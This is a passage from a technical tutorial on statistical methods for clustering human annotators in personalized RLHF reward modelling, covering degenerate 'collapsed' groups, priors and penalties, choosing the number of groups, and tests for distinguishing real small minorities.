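where a and b are the numbers of added choices for and against answer A. They need not be whole numbers. Galindo-Garre and Vermunt recommended priors of this kind for latent class models in 2006. Latent GOLD's default priors serve the same purpose, and Statistical Innovations' *I. Boundary, identification and local solution issues* explains that they also keep the variances of continuous data above zero.

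Dan picked the detailed answer ten times out of ten. If the prior adds half a choice each way, the estimated probability of picking the detailed answer in a component that contains only Dan is 10.5/11 = 95%, so the reward difference is 3.0 instead of infinity. The prior also keeps Dawid and Skene's error rates from getting stuck at 0. If Ana caught all three harmful answers on record, the estimated rate of missing them becomes 0.5/4 = 12.5% instead of 0, and Ana can no longer overrule nine reasonably accurate annotators.

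In some cases, the added choices remove a one-person group altogether. Eva, for example, is one of 30 annotators who judged the same 50 pairs. If a component is fitted to Eva's answers alone, without a prior, it predicts each of them with probability 1. With half a choice added each way, that probability drops to (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.75 per pair. The existing group already gives Eva's choices a typical probability of 0.7, so the gain in log-likelihood falls from 17.8 to 3.4, which is less than the 4.4 lost by giving Eva a separate group. The component's responsibility for Eva drops to 0.52 after one round of EM and 0.002 after two. The component ends up empty, with probabilities close to 50%, which makes it easier to recognize than a collapsed one. A component fitted to two annotators with identical answers would still remain.

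This protection distorts the estimates for small real groups the most. One added choice per pair makes up 1% of the evidence for a group of 100 annotators but a quarter of it for a group of three. If the added choices follow the overall frequencies instead of an even split, they make every small group look more like the majority.

### Two programs for the same model

Software for the same model can behave very differently. Lyu and Gu simulated yes/no answers from three groups and compared EM in Latent GOLD with EM in poLCA, a widely used R package. The table gives the percentage of people each program put in the wrong group:

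| People | Questions | poLCA | Latent GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 95 | 30.2 | 6.5 |
| 95 | 95 | 46.4 | 26.1 |
| 75 | 150 | 50.0 | 28.0 |

In another simulation, where most probabilities of a yes were close to 0, a run counted as a failure if it lost a group or stopped with an error. poLCA failed more often as the numbers of people and questions grew.

Lyu and Gu attribute Latent GOLD's advantage to its safeguards against underflow, which occurs when a number is too small for the computer to store. The default priors may also have contributed, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Working with logarithms of probabilities prevents underflow but doesn't help with estimates of exactly 0. If every group has an estimated probability of 0 for one of a person's answers, all the groups have zero likelihood and the responsibilities are 0/0, which a prior prevents.

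### Penalties on rewards

A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)|β|² from the reward model's log-likelihood, where |β|² is the sum of the squared feature weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps growing with the weights while the likelihood levels off, so the best weights are finite even under separation. For Dan's ten choices and a single weight, the estimated reward difference is 1.6 with λ = 1, 3.4 with λ = 0.1 and 5.2 with λ = 0.01. In a collapsed component, the choice of λ largely determines how strong the estimated preference is.

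With thousands of features, the same λ has much less effect, because many tiny weights can add up to a large reward difference. Suppose the feature differences in a group's comparisons are at right angles to each other and have a squared length of 4,096, or about 1 per feature. With λ = 1, the model can then give every chosen answer a reward 6.5 higher than the rejected one, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8%, whatever the annotators chose. An analyst cannot rely on a λ from a small model to protect a large one, and should choose it by how well the fit predicts held-out comparisons.

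Firth's penalty needs no such choice. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. Under separation, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 as the weights grow, so the determinant approaches zero and the penalty pulls the weights back. In Dan's case, this is exactly the same as adding half a choice each way, so the reward difference is again 3.0. But if a group has fewer comparisons than features, the determinant is zero for all weights and the penalty cannot be used. The method therefore suits rewards with a few declared features, such as length or the presence of sources, better than rewards computed by a head on a language model.

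### Reward features shared across groups

Groups can also share most of what the model learns. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, write the reward weights of group k as

βₖ = B wₖ,

where B is a matrix with one column for each of a few shared traits, and wₖ contains the group's weights on those traits. The trait weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. All annotators' choices help to estimate B, so a small group's own choices only have to determine the few numbers in wₖ.

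Mukherjee and colleagues developed SharedRep-RLHF after finding that MaxMin-RLHF serves small minorities badly. In their test on film reviews, the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF's results for the two groups became comparable only when the minority reached about 20%. A separate reward model for the minority learns only from that group's labels, and with a hundredth of the labels, the bound on its error is ten times as wide. With shared traits, the bound depends on the size of the whole dataset. Across tasks in sentiment, mathematics and dialogue, SharedRep-RLHF improved on MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% in win rate, which measures how often a judge prefers one model's answers to the other's.

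These results assume that the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to. Sharing gives less protection when EM has to find the groups. If the model has at least as many traits as groups, each group can put a weight of 1 on its own column of B. The groups then share nothing, and a component can fit one person with thousands of free parameters, as before. To prevent this, the analyst can use fewer traits than groups or estimate B in advance and freeze it. With eight frozen traits, a group has only seven free weights, far too few to fit 50 arbitrary choices. But the model then cannot represent a minority whose tastes fall outside the shared traits.

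### PREC and leaky updates

PREC, Kim and colleagues' July 2026 method for grouping robot users, combines frozen features with a change to hard assignment. Kim and colleagues first train an encoder to predict how the robot's state changes from one moment to the next, using everyone's recordings of robot movement but none of their good/bad labels. They then freeze the encoder and train a small reward model for each cluster on top of it.

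After a hard assignment, a small cluster retrained only on its own users would overfit their labels, which is why Kim and colleagues call the usual update brittle. PREC instead gives user i the following weight in the training of cluster k:

- 1, if the user belongs to the cluster
- ν = 0.05, if the user belongs to another cluster.

They call ν the leak. It works like the added observations in a latent class model, except that the extra evidence comes from real users. In a population of 30 with a leak of 0.05, a cluster with one member gives that member's labels a total weight of 1 and everyone else's a total weight of 29 × 0.05 = 1.45. In a cluster of ten, the members' total weight is ten times the outsiders'. This balance depends on the size of the population, so a larger study would need a smaller leak. With 1,500 annotators and the same leak, outsiders would supply 83% of the weight in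 a group of 15, and the estimates for a real minority of that size would come mostly from the majority's labels.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with fixed shares, no round decreases a certain lower bound on the mixture likelihood. This guarantees that the bound settles, but not that every cluster keeps a reasonable number of users.

The experiments used four simulated robots and 30 scripted users, with no real annotators. Each user was a set of three weights on qualities such as stable posture and energy efficiency, and labelled a recording "good" if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. Users labelled 50 or 100 recordings each, depending on the robot. Kim and colleagues then trained one control policy per cluster and measured how well the resulting movement matched each user's weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, averages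 the results for two, three and five clusters. Each cell gives the mean welfare of all users, followed by the mean for the worst-off 30%:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither encoder nor leak | 0.786 / 0.555 | 0.413 / 0.132 | 0.680 / 0.564 | 0.482 / 0.188 |
| Leak only | 0.784 / 0.545 | 0.417 / 0.141 | 0.643 / 0.510 | 0.512 / 0.425 |
| Encoder only | 0.790 / 0.565 | 0.436 / 0.146 | 0.747 / 0.553 | 0.551 / 0.364 |
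| Both | 0.798 / 0.574 | 0.468 / 0.165 | 0.766 / 0.585 | 0.577 / 0.481 |

With the pretrained encoder, the leak improved every result. The largest gain, from 0.364 to 0.481, was for the worst-off users in Walker2d. Without the encoder, the leak helped in Walker2d and slightly in Ant, but it lowered mean welfare in Hopper from 0.680 to 0.643. Kim and colleagues write that removing both parts gives the weakest version, but in Hopper and HalfCheetah the version with only the leak did worse than the version with neither part on both measures. One possible explanation is that outsiders' labels help only when the features are good enough for the reward model to generalize from them.

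The ablation measures welfare, not how many clusters shrank to one or two users, so it is only indirect evidence that the leak prevents collapse. The scripted users also applied fixed weights to the same three qualities, and Kim and colleagues leave real human preferences to future work.

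## Choosing the number of groups

All the remedies for collapse take the number of groups, K, as given, but setting K too high can cause collapse. Suppose two groups describe a population well and the analyst fits three. The extra component can have a share of zero or copy one of the other two, neither of which changes the likelihood. It can also describe a few annotators exactly, which often raises the likelihood, so maximizing the likelihood tends to produce a collapsed component.

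Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, show that an extra group can be arbitrary. They fitted three bell curves to a standard set of enzyme measurements, then four, using two different priors on the group shares. With one prior, the largest group, which held 61% of the data, split into groups of 38% and 23%. With the other, it stayed whole, and a new group holding 1.2% of the data covered the few largest measurements. The overall curve hardly changed in either case.

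An extra group also slows EM down. Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, fitted two groups with equal, fixed shares to data from a single bell curve. Both fitted centres should match the true centre, but halving their distance from it takes 16 times as many observations, instead of the usual four. Even with unlimited data, EM needs about 50 rounds to bring the centres from 1 standard deviation away to 0.1, and about 5,000 to reach 0.01. An analyst who stops early will report two groups that differ slightly, although there is only one.

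### The Bayesian information criterion

Since extra groups never lower the best attainable likelihood, analysts usually add a penalty for them. The most common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log L + v log n,

where L is the highest likelihood, v is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. The analyst fits several values of K and keeps the one with the lowest BIC.

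If a component's spread can shrink to zero, log L is infinite and BIC is minus infinity for every K above 1. In practice, a floor on the spread makes BIC finite, and the result then depends on the floor. For the seven harshness scores used earlier, log n is 1.95. One bell curve has two parameters, and two bell curves have five (two means, two spreads and a share):

| Fit | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|
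| One group | −11.61 | 27.1 |
| Two groups, one-point group with spread 1 | −10.07 | 29.9 |
| Two groups, one-point group with spread 0.1 | −7.81 | 25.4 |
| Two groups, one-point group with spread 0.001 | −3.21 | 16.1 |

With a floor of 0.1 or lower, BIC favours two groups, one of which contains only the score 3.0. The variance penalties of Ridolfi and Idier or of Chen, Tan and Zhang bring the two-group BIC back up to about 29, so an analyst using either penalty would choose one group.

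With choice data, BIC is always finite, but its justification can still fail. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, a Bayesian quantity that averages the likelihood over all parameter values instead of taking its maximum. The approximation assumes that the log-likelihood has a single peak shaped like an upside-down parabola. A boundary solution has no such peak, because the likelihood keeps rising as the reward differences grow.

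An unnecessary group breaks the assumption even without a boundary. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, simulated a model with two bell curves and three free parameters. If BIC's approximation holds, twice the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the true distribution, should fall by 3 for each unit of log n. It fell by 2.98 when the data came from two groups, but by only 1.62 when they came from one. A one-group model has a single free parameter, its mean, which accounts for a fall of 1. The penalty for the unnecessary group should therefore be only about 0.62, but BIC uses 2. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) gives the same explanation, that the effective number of parameters no longer equals the number in the formula. Drton and Plummer's own criterion, sBIC, corrects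 the penalty, but it needs mathematical results about each model that nobody has worked out for neural reward models.

For those models, it isn't clear how to count the parameters or the observations. With 30 annotators making 50 choices each and a linear reward head on the 4,096 features of Mistral 7B, a second group adds 4,097 parameters, which raises the BIC penalty by 4,097 × log 30, or about 13,900. The single group's log-likelihood was −535 in the earlier example, so even a perfect fit could offset only 1,070 of that. BIC would therefore select one group even if half the annotators always disagreed with the other half. Counting the 1,500 choices as the observations, instead of the 30 annotators, would more than double the penalty. Regularization reduces the effective number of parameters, but there is no agreed way to calculate that number.

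Other penalties have similar problems. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces log n with 2, and Celeux and colleagues report that it tends to choose too many groups. A version with 3 instead of 2 works well for latent class models of categorical data, though they call the reasons largely mysterious.

Some analysts choose the number of groups by looking at the fitted probabilities as well as criteria such as BIC. *Exploring associations between early substance use and longitudinal socio-occupational functioning* fitted latent classes to the histories of young people in a mental health service. BIC was 5,895.5 for two classes, 5,781.5 for three and about 5,727 for four. The researchers judged that three classes fitted best but used two, with 243 and 203 members, partly because the two-class model had fewer probabilities on the boundary (0 or 1).

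### Likelihood on held-out annotators

A more direct check, which needs no parameter count, is whether an extra group improves predictions for annotators left out of the fit. The analyst sets aside a random fifth of the annotators, fits one, two, three or more groups to the rest, and computes the mixture likelihood of the held-out annotators' choices with all shares and rewards fixed. The analyst does this five times, holding out a different fifth each time, so that every annotator is tested once.

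Eva's one-person group raised the log-likelihood of the 30 training annotators by 13.4. For a new annotator who doesn't share Eva's exact record, the group contributes almost nothing, and its 1/30 share reduces the weight of the group that predicts that person, so the annotator's log-likelihood falls by log(30/29), or 0.034. This loss is small but consistent, so the analyst should compare the fits person by person on new annotators and add a group only if the average gain is clearly above zero.

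The held-out check has two weaknesses. If the analyst fits bell curves to whole-number ratings, a component that has collapsed onto the rating 4 gives a huge density to every held-out 4, so the collapse raises the held-out likelihood too. Treating the ratings as categories avoids this. The check can also miss small groups. If six of 300 annotators form a real minority, a random fifth contains none of them about 26% of the time, so a single split may not show that their group is useful.

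Holding out some of each annotator's comparisons, instead of whole annotators, tests whether the model can predict new choices by annotators in the training data. This is more useful for judging a particular group than for choosing K.

### The bootstrap test

The usual likelihood-ratio test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood from an extra parameter with a standard chi-squared distribution. That distribution is wrong for an extra group. If the group doesn't exist, its share is zero, at the edge of the allowed range, and its rewards could be anything. In 1987, McLachlan proposed finding the right distribution by simulation. To test K groups against K − 1, the analyst follows these steps:

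1. Fit both models to the real data and record the gain in log-likelihood.
2. Simulate a dataset from the fit with K − 1 groups, with the same number of annotators and the same comparisons per person.
3. Fit both models to the simulated data and record the gain there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 99 times.
5. Keep K − 1 groups unless the real gain exceeds about 95% of the simulated ones.

This works well against collapse because fits to the simulated data can collapse too. In Eva's case, the single group gives a typical annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 each. A dataset simulated from that group will nearly always contain someone whose choices are at least as hard to predict as Eva's, and a flexible second component can fit that person exactly for a gain of 13.4 or more. The gain on the real data is therefore not unusual. The comparison is fair only if every fit uses the same floor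 or penalty, number of starts and stopping rule. With bell curves and no floor, both the real and the simulated gains can be infinite.

The test takes a lot of compute. EM-DPO with five rounds needs 15 DPO runs for three groups and 20 for four, so 99 simulated datasets would take 3,465 runs with a single start per fit. A small reward model on frozen features is more practical. Celeux and colleagues note that the test is biased because the simulations use parameters estimated from the same data. A second layer of simulation can correct this but multiplies the number of runs again. They also note that analysts rarely use such tests to choose K.

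Rejecting K − 1 groups shows that K − 1 groups of the assumed form fit badly. That can happen because the form is wrong, so the rejection doesn't establish that there are K groups.

### Agreement between random halves

A third procedure checks whether fits to different annotators produce the same groups. The analyst splits the annotators at random, fits K groups to each half from new starting values, and uses each fit to assign all the annotators to groups. If the groups are real and well separated, the two sets of assignments should largely agree. The analyst repeats this over many splits and looks for the largest K at which agreement stays high. Agreement is always perfect at K = 1, so this procedure can detect a K that is too high, but the analyst needs the held-out likelihood to detect one that is too low.

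The adjusted Rand index, the standard measure of agreement, is 1 for identical placements and about 0 for chance. It can stay close to 1 despite a collapse, as when both fits find the same two large groups among 300 annotators and each adds a different one-person group. A better check is to match the groups one by one and report the worst match, measured as the number of annotators in both versions of a group divided by the number in at least one, which is 0 for the two one-person groups.

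### Two, three and five groups in a simulated population

In an experiment by Aouad and colleagues, two groups beat a single reward model, but three and five did worse. The researchers scored each K by how close the average of its groups came to the population's true average reward, which a real developer could not observe. The data had no true K, because each of the 200 personas had its own reward weights. The answers came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and GPT-4o-mini supplied each persona's probability of preferring one answer to another. On a random pair of answers, these probabilities differed between two personas by only about ten percentage points on average. The reward was linear in 2,880 features from the last layer of gpt-oss-20b. Aouad and colleagues averaged the results for their 4,000 users, with five comparisons each, over 20 runs.

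They offer two explanations, too few users per group or a spurious EM solution. The break-even inequality suggests a more specific possibility, which they did not test. In this population, an exact group breaks even at about 8% of users, or 330 people, who together supply only 1,650 comparisons. Because 1,650 is less than 2,880, the features can generally fit any 330 users' choices exactly, whatever those choices are.

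That size assumes that the existing fit predicts the group's choices no better than a coin toss. If the fit instead gives those choices a typical probability of 0.6, the group needs about 19% of the users, or about 3,800 comparisons. That is more than the 2,880 features but fewer than the roughly 5,760 random choices that this many features can usually separate.

The same limit is consistent with the results. Two equal groups would have 10,000 comparisons each, far too many to fit exactly by chance. Three would have about 6,700 each, slightly above the limit, so a group somewhat smaller than average would fall within it. Five would have 4,000 each, which is within the limit. Collapse was even easier in this experiment because hard assignment without shares removes the 8% threshold.

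The averaging step may have made any collapse more damaging. The paper's text weights each group's rewards by its number of users, but its algorithm listing averages the K groups equally. If the code followed the listing, a group with a handful of users would count as much as one with 2,000. The groups' sizes and their accuracy on training and held-out choices would show whether any had collapsed, but the published comparison gives only the error of the average.

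### Groups made from a continuous spread

A fit with no collapsed groups can still contain too many groups, because several components can together approximate a single irregular distribution. Bauer and Curran showed this in 2003 with growth mixture models, which group people by how they change over time. When they simulated a single population with non-normal scores, the usual criteria favoured more than one group.

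Harshness scores could easily be skewed. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, most annotators are close to the most lenient and progressively fewer are harsher. This population has no types, but a mixture with 80% of annotators centred on 0.6 (with a spread of 0.43) and 20% centred on 2.6 (with a spread of 1) fits it better than the best single bell curve, by an average of about 0.22 units of log-likelihood per annotator. With 300 annotators the expected gain is more than 60, while BIC's penalty for the three extra parameters is equivalent to only 8.6, so the analyst would report a lenient majority and a harsh minority. The mixture would also fit held-out annotators better, since they come from the same skewed population, and fitting it to random halves of the data would reproduce the same two groups.

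More data make this worse, because the gain in fit from an extra component grows in proportion to the number of annotators, while BIC's penalty grows only with its logarithm. Celeux and colleagues report that on real data, BIC often selects many groups, or even the highest number the analyst tried. If the selected K keeps rising as annotators join the study, the extra components probably describe the shape of a group's distribution rather than new annotator types.

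*Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* attributes the confusion between real and spurious groups to the two uses of mixture models, finding subgroups and approximating oddly shaped distributions. Researchers apply the same fit statistics to both and then interpret spurious groups as meaningful.

The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) is meant to separate the two uses. It adds a penalty for annotators whose responsibilities are split between groups, so models with overlapping components score worse. Celeux and colleagues compare it with BIC on 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, described by their length and the wait before the next one. The data form two obvious clusters. The best model by BIC, by a small margin, has three components, two of which share one irregular cluster. The best model by ICL, by a clear margin, has two. But ICL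 does not protect against collapse, because the responsibilities for a one-person group are almost exactly 0 or 1, which makes the extra penalty close to zero.

Choice data cannot always show whether annotators' preferences fall into discrete groups or vary continuously. Suppose each annotator makes nine independent choices between a detailed and a brief answer, picking the detailed one with a personal probability q. The distribution of the number of detailed choices depends only on the population averages of q, q², ..., q⁹. For any continuous distribution of q, some set of at most five values, weighted suitably, has exactly the same nine averages. A model with five groups therefore fits as well as the true continuous distribution, and adding more annotators would not distinguish the two.

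Defenders of mixtures reply that groups can be useful without being real types. In *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations*, Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) note that individual differences are often plausibly continuous, but that theory seldom indicates what shape of distribution to expect. A few groups can approximate the distribution without the analyst having to guess its shape. In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, a commentary on Bauer and Curran's work, Muthén recommends checking whether the groups predict some other outcome. His example is whether poor progress in mathematics in grades 7 to 10 predicts dropping out of high school.

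The reply is partly convincing for a developer who can afford to train only three policies. The developer has to divide the annotators somehow, and splitting a continuous range into three groups may serve people better than training one policy for everyone. K is then a design decision, which the developer can judge by how well the policies serve held-out annotators. The approximation is not evidence that three kinds of people exist, or that a group's share is the size of a real community.

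### How many kinds of sexism annotator?

The annotator clusters in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* show how much K can depend on the criterion. The researchers described each annotator by three numbers: how often they called a tweet sexist (the yes rate), how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly they used the two labels. They ran K-means with 2 to 20 clusters and compared silhouette scores, which are high when people are close to their own cluster and far from the next one. For the English-language annotators, three clusters scored best, at 0.43, with 75, 224 and 49 people in them.

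For the 390 Spanish-language annotators, the criteria disagreed:

| Clusters | Silhouette score | Average distance from the cluster's mean yes rate | Smallest gap between clusters' mean yes rates | Smallest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.465 | 0.099 | 0.188 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.349 | 0.059 | 0.204 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 14% |

The silhouette score is highest for two clusters and slightly higher for four than for three. The researchers chose three because, with two, annotators with yes rates from 7% to 89% were in the same cluster. They planned to train one language model per cluster to imitate its members, so differences in yes rate mattered more than overall compactness. Three clusters also matched the English design. With five, the smallest Spanish cluster shrank to 3% of annotators.

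The choice of features also affects the number of groups. When the researchers dropped the yes rate and kept the other two features, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters in both languages. Forcing three clusters on the Spanish data then gave groups that barely resembled the original ones, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.14. The evenness of someone's labels depends only on their yes rate, but it is the same at 20% yes as at 80%, so people with these two rates look alike when the yes rate is left out.

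The yes rates are also noisy. Each annotator judged about 57 tweets, so a typical yes rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Annotators worked in sets of six, and no two sets saw the same tweets, so a high yes rate may partly reflect a batch with more sexist tweets.

Sometimes K is chosen for reasons unrelated to the annotators' preferences. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) clustered annotators by agreement across 40 datasets in 18 languages. It set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who had labelled any one text, preferably an odd number so that votes between clusters would not tie. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, every text had at least three annotators, so the 11 annotators were grouped into three clusters.

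## Telling a collapsed group from a small real minority

You can't tell from a group's size in a finished fit whether it is collapsed or real. A collapsed component can hold 30% of the annotators if they all gave the same rating, while a real minority can be as small as four people out of 200. An analyst who deletes every group below 5% will remove some collapsed components, but also any real minority of that size. The remaining reward models will then fail to represent that minority's preferences, as a pooled model does.

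### Reading the fit

A group's effective number of members is the sum of its responsibilities over all annotators. A sum of 4 can come from four people with responsibilities near 1, or from 200 people with responsibilities of 0.02, in which case the group has no members of its own. Listing the largest individual responsibilities alongside the sum distinguishes the two cases.

For scores or embeddings, the analyst should compare the effective number of members with the number of dimensions and check the group's smallest variance. *Anomaly and Novelty detection for robust semi-supervised learning* (2019) gives a clear example of collapse, from a method that searches new data for classes missing from the training data. In one fit, the hidden class found among 300 points contained only two points, and its covariance matrix had a determinant below 10^(−10). A floor or a penalty on the variance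 can hide the small variance, as it did with the harshness scores.

The significance of a perfect fit to a group's choices depends on the number of labels compared with the number of parameters. Predicting all 80 of a group's choices is unremarkable if the reward has 4,096 features. If the reward has only five declared features, Cover's formula gives a chance of about 3 in 10^18 that it could fit 80 random choices perfectly. A perfect fit then shows that the choices follow some pattern, though the whole population may share it.

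Another sign of collapse is a variance or reward norm (the overall size of the reward weights) that is still changing in the last round. The analyst can check this by training for ten times as many steps. An ordinary estimate does not change, but under separation the reward difference keeps growing, by about 2.3 for someone like Dan, who picked the detailed answer every time. A real minority with very consistent tastes would also produce this growth.

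Responsibilities near 0 or 1 are little evidence of collapse when every annotator has hundreds of labels. They are more suspicious when each annotator has only five labels and most are split between groups, but one group has a responsibility of 0.999 for two annotators and almost 0 for everyone else.

### Empty, duplicate and merged groups

Collapse is not the only way a fit can go wrong. One quick check is to delete a component temporarily, rescale the other shares so that they add up to 1, and recompute the log-likelihood:

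| Problem | Responsibilities | Effect of deleting the component |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed group | Near 1 for a few annotators, near 0 for the rest | Log-likelihood falls, by 13.4 in Eva's case |
| Emptied group | Near 0 for everyone | Almost none |
| Two duplicate groups | Split between the two in the ratio of their shares, for every annotator | Almost none, if the duplicate takes over the share |
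| One group that absorbs everyone | Near 1 for everyone in that group | Almost none, for any of the other groups |

To find duplicate groups, the analyst should check whether they give similar predicted probabilities on the same comparisons, rather than whether their parameters are similar, because two reward models can have very different weights and still predict the same choices.

An EM fit may put every annotator in one group because the population has only one set of preferences, or because there are too few labels to tell several sets apart. Under hard assignment, this can also happen by accident. If one reward model starts out slightly better for every annotator, it receives all the training data and the others are never trained. Rerunning the fit from new starting values can distinguish this accident from the other two explanations.

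When two fitted groups duplicate one real group, another fitted group often merges several real ones. *Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) proves that when EM stops at a poor solution for well-separated groups, either several fitted centres lie near one true centre, or one fitted centre lies near the average of several true ones. Because K is fixed, a component that duplicates one group can't fit another. An analyst who finds two copies of the majority should therefore check whether another fitted group combines two real minorities.

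### When a neural model ignores its annotator variable

Some models describe each annotator by a list of numbers instead of a group. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced one such method, VPL. An encoder network reads some of an annotator's choices and produces a probability distribution for a list of numbers, z. One reward model then scores answers for everyone, using both the text and z. Training maximizes

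(log-likelihood of the choices) − β × (divergence of the annotator's distribution of z from a standard bell curve),

where β is a weight that the developer chooses. The second term is zero if the encoder returns the standard bell curve for every annotator. If the reward model can predict the choices almost as well from the text alone, training can end there. This is posterior collapse, and it leaves a single reward model for everyone. It is nearly the opposite of a collapsed component, which fits a few annotators too closely.

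*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports posterior collapse in VPL. The hardest dataset had simulated users who each judged answers by one of four criteria, such as honesty. No number in z varied noticeably between users in any of the six settings. With the smaller of the two language models, VPL predicted 57.0% of choices, compared with 57.1% for a single reward model. The paper's own method, which trains the encoder to give opposite values of z to users with opposite choices, predicted 61.6%.

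The number of active dimensions, meaning entries of z that vary between users, can be misleading because an encoder can distinguish between users while hardly improving the predictions. On an easier dataset with two criteria, 88% of the dimensions were active in one VPL setting, but accuracy was 62.37%, compared with 62.25% for the single reward model.

More direct checks change the encoder's input or output. Kim and Kim reversed all of a user's choices and re-encoded them. The average of z changed sign in a healthy model but stayed the same in a collapsed one. They also replaced z with random noise, which made no difference to a collapsed model's predictions. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) replaced each person's z with another person's. In their model of answers to the World Values Survey, using the right person's z raised accuracy on held-out questions by 8.7 percentage points.

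*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses "posterior collapse" in a second sense, for a numerical failure in two simulated robot tasks where VPL's encoder began to return invalid numbers. This failure is easy to notice because training breaks down, whereas a model that ignores z trains normally.

### Four tests of a small group

If the group looks neither empty nor duplicated, the weakest useful test is whether it reappears when EM is restarted. The analyst runs EM from, say, 20 starting points and looks for a group with roughly the same members, even if its number in the output changes. *Model-based Clustering using Automatic Differentiation* (2020) cites earlier findings that spurious groups often appear from only some starting values. The analyst should look at every run, not just the one with the highest likelihood, since that likelihood may be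 "too high", in the words of *Improved model-based clustering performance using Bayesian initialization averaging* (2015).

Restarts can make a collapsed group look real, and they can miss a real minority. EM can fit a component to an isolated annotator, such as the one with a harshness score of 3.0, from many starting points. A real group can also be hard to find. Kuang and Ooi report that EM for mixtures of regressions can do badly with only three groups and ten features. If one start in ten finds a real minority, there is a 12% chance that 20 starts will all miss it.

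In the second test, the analyst removes one member of the group and refits the model. A one-person group then disappears or re-forms around someone else. For a larger group, the analyst removes each member in turn and checks whether the group still forms and whether it predicts the removed person's choices better than the pooled model does. This test is stronger because the rewards are refitted without that person's labels. But EM originally grouped these people because their training choices were similar, and 200 annotators can form about 65 million different groups of four, so some will agree closely by chance.

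Held-out comparisons avoid this problem because they weren't used to form the group. The analyst sets aside some of every annotator's comparisons before the first round of EM, then tests the group's predictions on its members' held-out choices. The analyst should also test the pooled model on the same choices as a baseline. If nobody set any comparisons aside, the analyst can ask the members for new ones.

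A one-person group can pass the held-out test if that person has unusual but stable tastes, so the last and strongest test is whether the group recurs among new annotators. The analyst can freeze the group's rewards and look for new annotators whose choices those rewards predict well, or fit a new mixture to the new annotators and see whether a similar group appears. Testing a small group this way requires a large sample. If 2% of the population belongs to the group, a sample of 100 new annotators will include no members 13% of the time.

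### Four annotators out of 200

Suppose 200 annotators make 25 choices each, and the analyst trains on 20 of each annotator's choices and holds out the other five. The fit contains a group of four annotators, and that group's model correctly predicts all 80 of their training choices. The pooled model is right 60% of the time.

The perfect training fit adds little evidence that the group is a real minority. If the pooled model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 each time, then by the break-even formula from the section on choices, an exact group of four raises the log-likelihood by about 34, whether or not the four have anything in common.

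The 20 held-out choices are more informative. If the group's rewards are no better than the pooled model, each prediction has a 60% chance of being right. The table compares this with an 80% chance:

| Correct out of 20 | Chance of at least this many at 60% | Chance at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 99.7% |
| 14 | 25% | 91% |
| 16 | 5% | 63% |
| 18 | 0.4% | 21% |

A score of 11 correct doesn't support the group, because the pooled model's expected score is 12. A score of 18 would be strong evidence for the group if the choices were independent.

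The 80% column is a plausible upper limit, because people don't always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If all the comparisons were equally hard and there were no ties, this would mean each person makes their usual choice 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. No model could then predict more than 80% of new choices on average, so even a perfectly fitted real group would reach 18 out of 20 only about a fifth of the time. If a group scores 15 or 16, the analyst should collect more choices rather than delete it.

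The 0.4% figure is too low if the choices aren't independent. Each member made five choices, and one strong preference, such as a dislike of long answers, may decide all five. In the extreme case where each member's choices are either all right or all wrong, there are only four independent results, and all four come out right 13% of the time. The members may also have judged the same five pairs. If they always agreed, there would be five independent results, and all five would come out right 8% of the time. Held-out questions that rephrase training questions cause a similar problem, since a model can get them right by memorizing the earlier answers.

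The 60% is also an average over all annotators and comparisons. If these 20 comparisons are easy and the pooled model's rate on them is 75%, the chance of 18 or more rises to 9%. Comparing the two models on the same choices is a better test. Suppose the pooled model gets 12 of the 20 right, and the group's model corrects seven of its eight errors but makes one new error. If the models were equally good, at least seven of the eight disagreements would favour the group's model 3.5% of the time. This is still some evidence, but much weaker than a 0.4% chance would be. Looking at several small groups weakens it further. With five such groups, the chance that at least one reaches 18 by luck at the 60% rate is 1.8%, even if all the choices are independent.

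A better response to 18 correct is to ask each of the four members for 25 new choices on varied prompts. If the group's true accuracy is 80%, the expected result is 80 correct out of 100, about four standard errors above the pooled rate. Xu and colleagues calculate margins of error by resampling whole people instead of single choices, which accounts for related choices by the same person, but such margins are unreliable with only four people. More choices can show that these four differ from the majority, but finding out whether other people share their tastes requires new annotators.

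### Groups that share a habit

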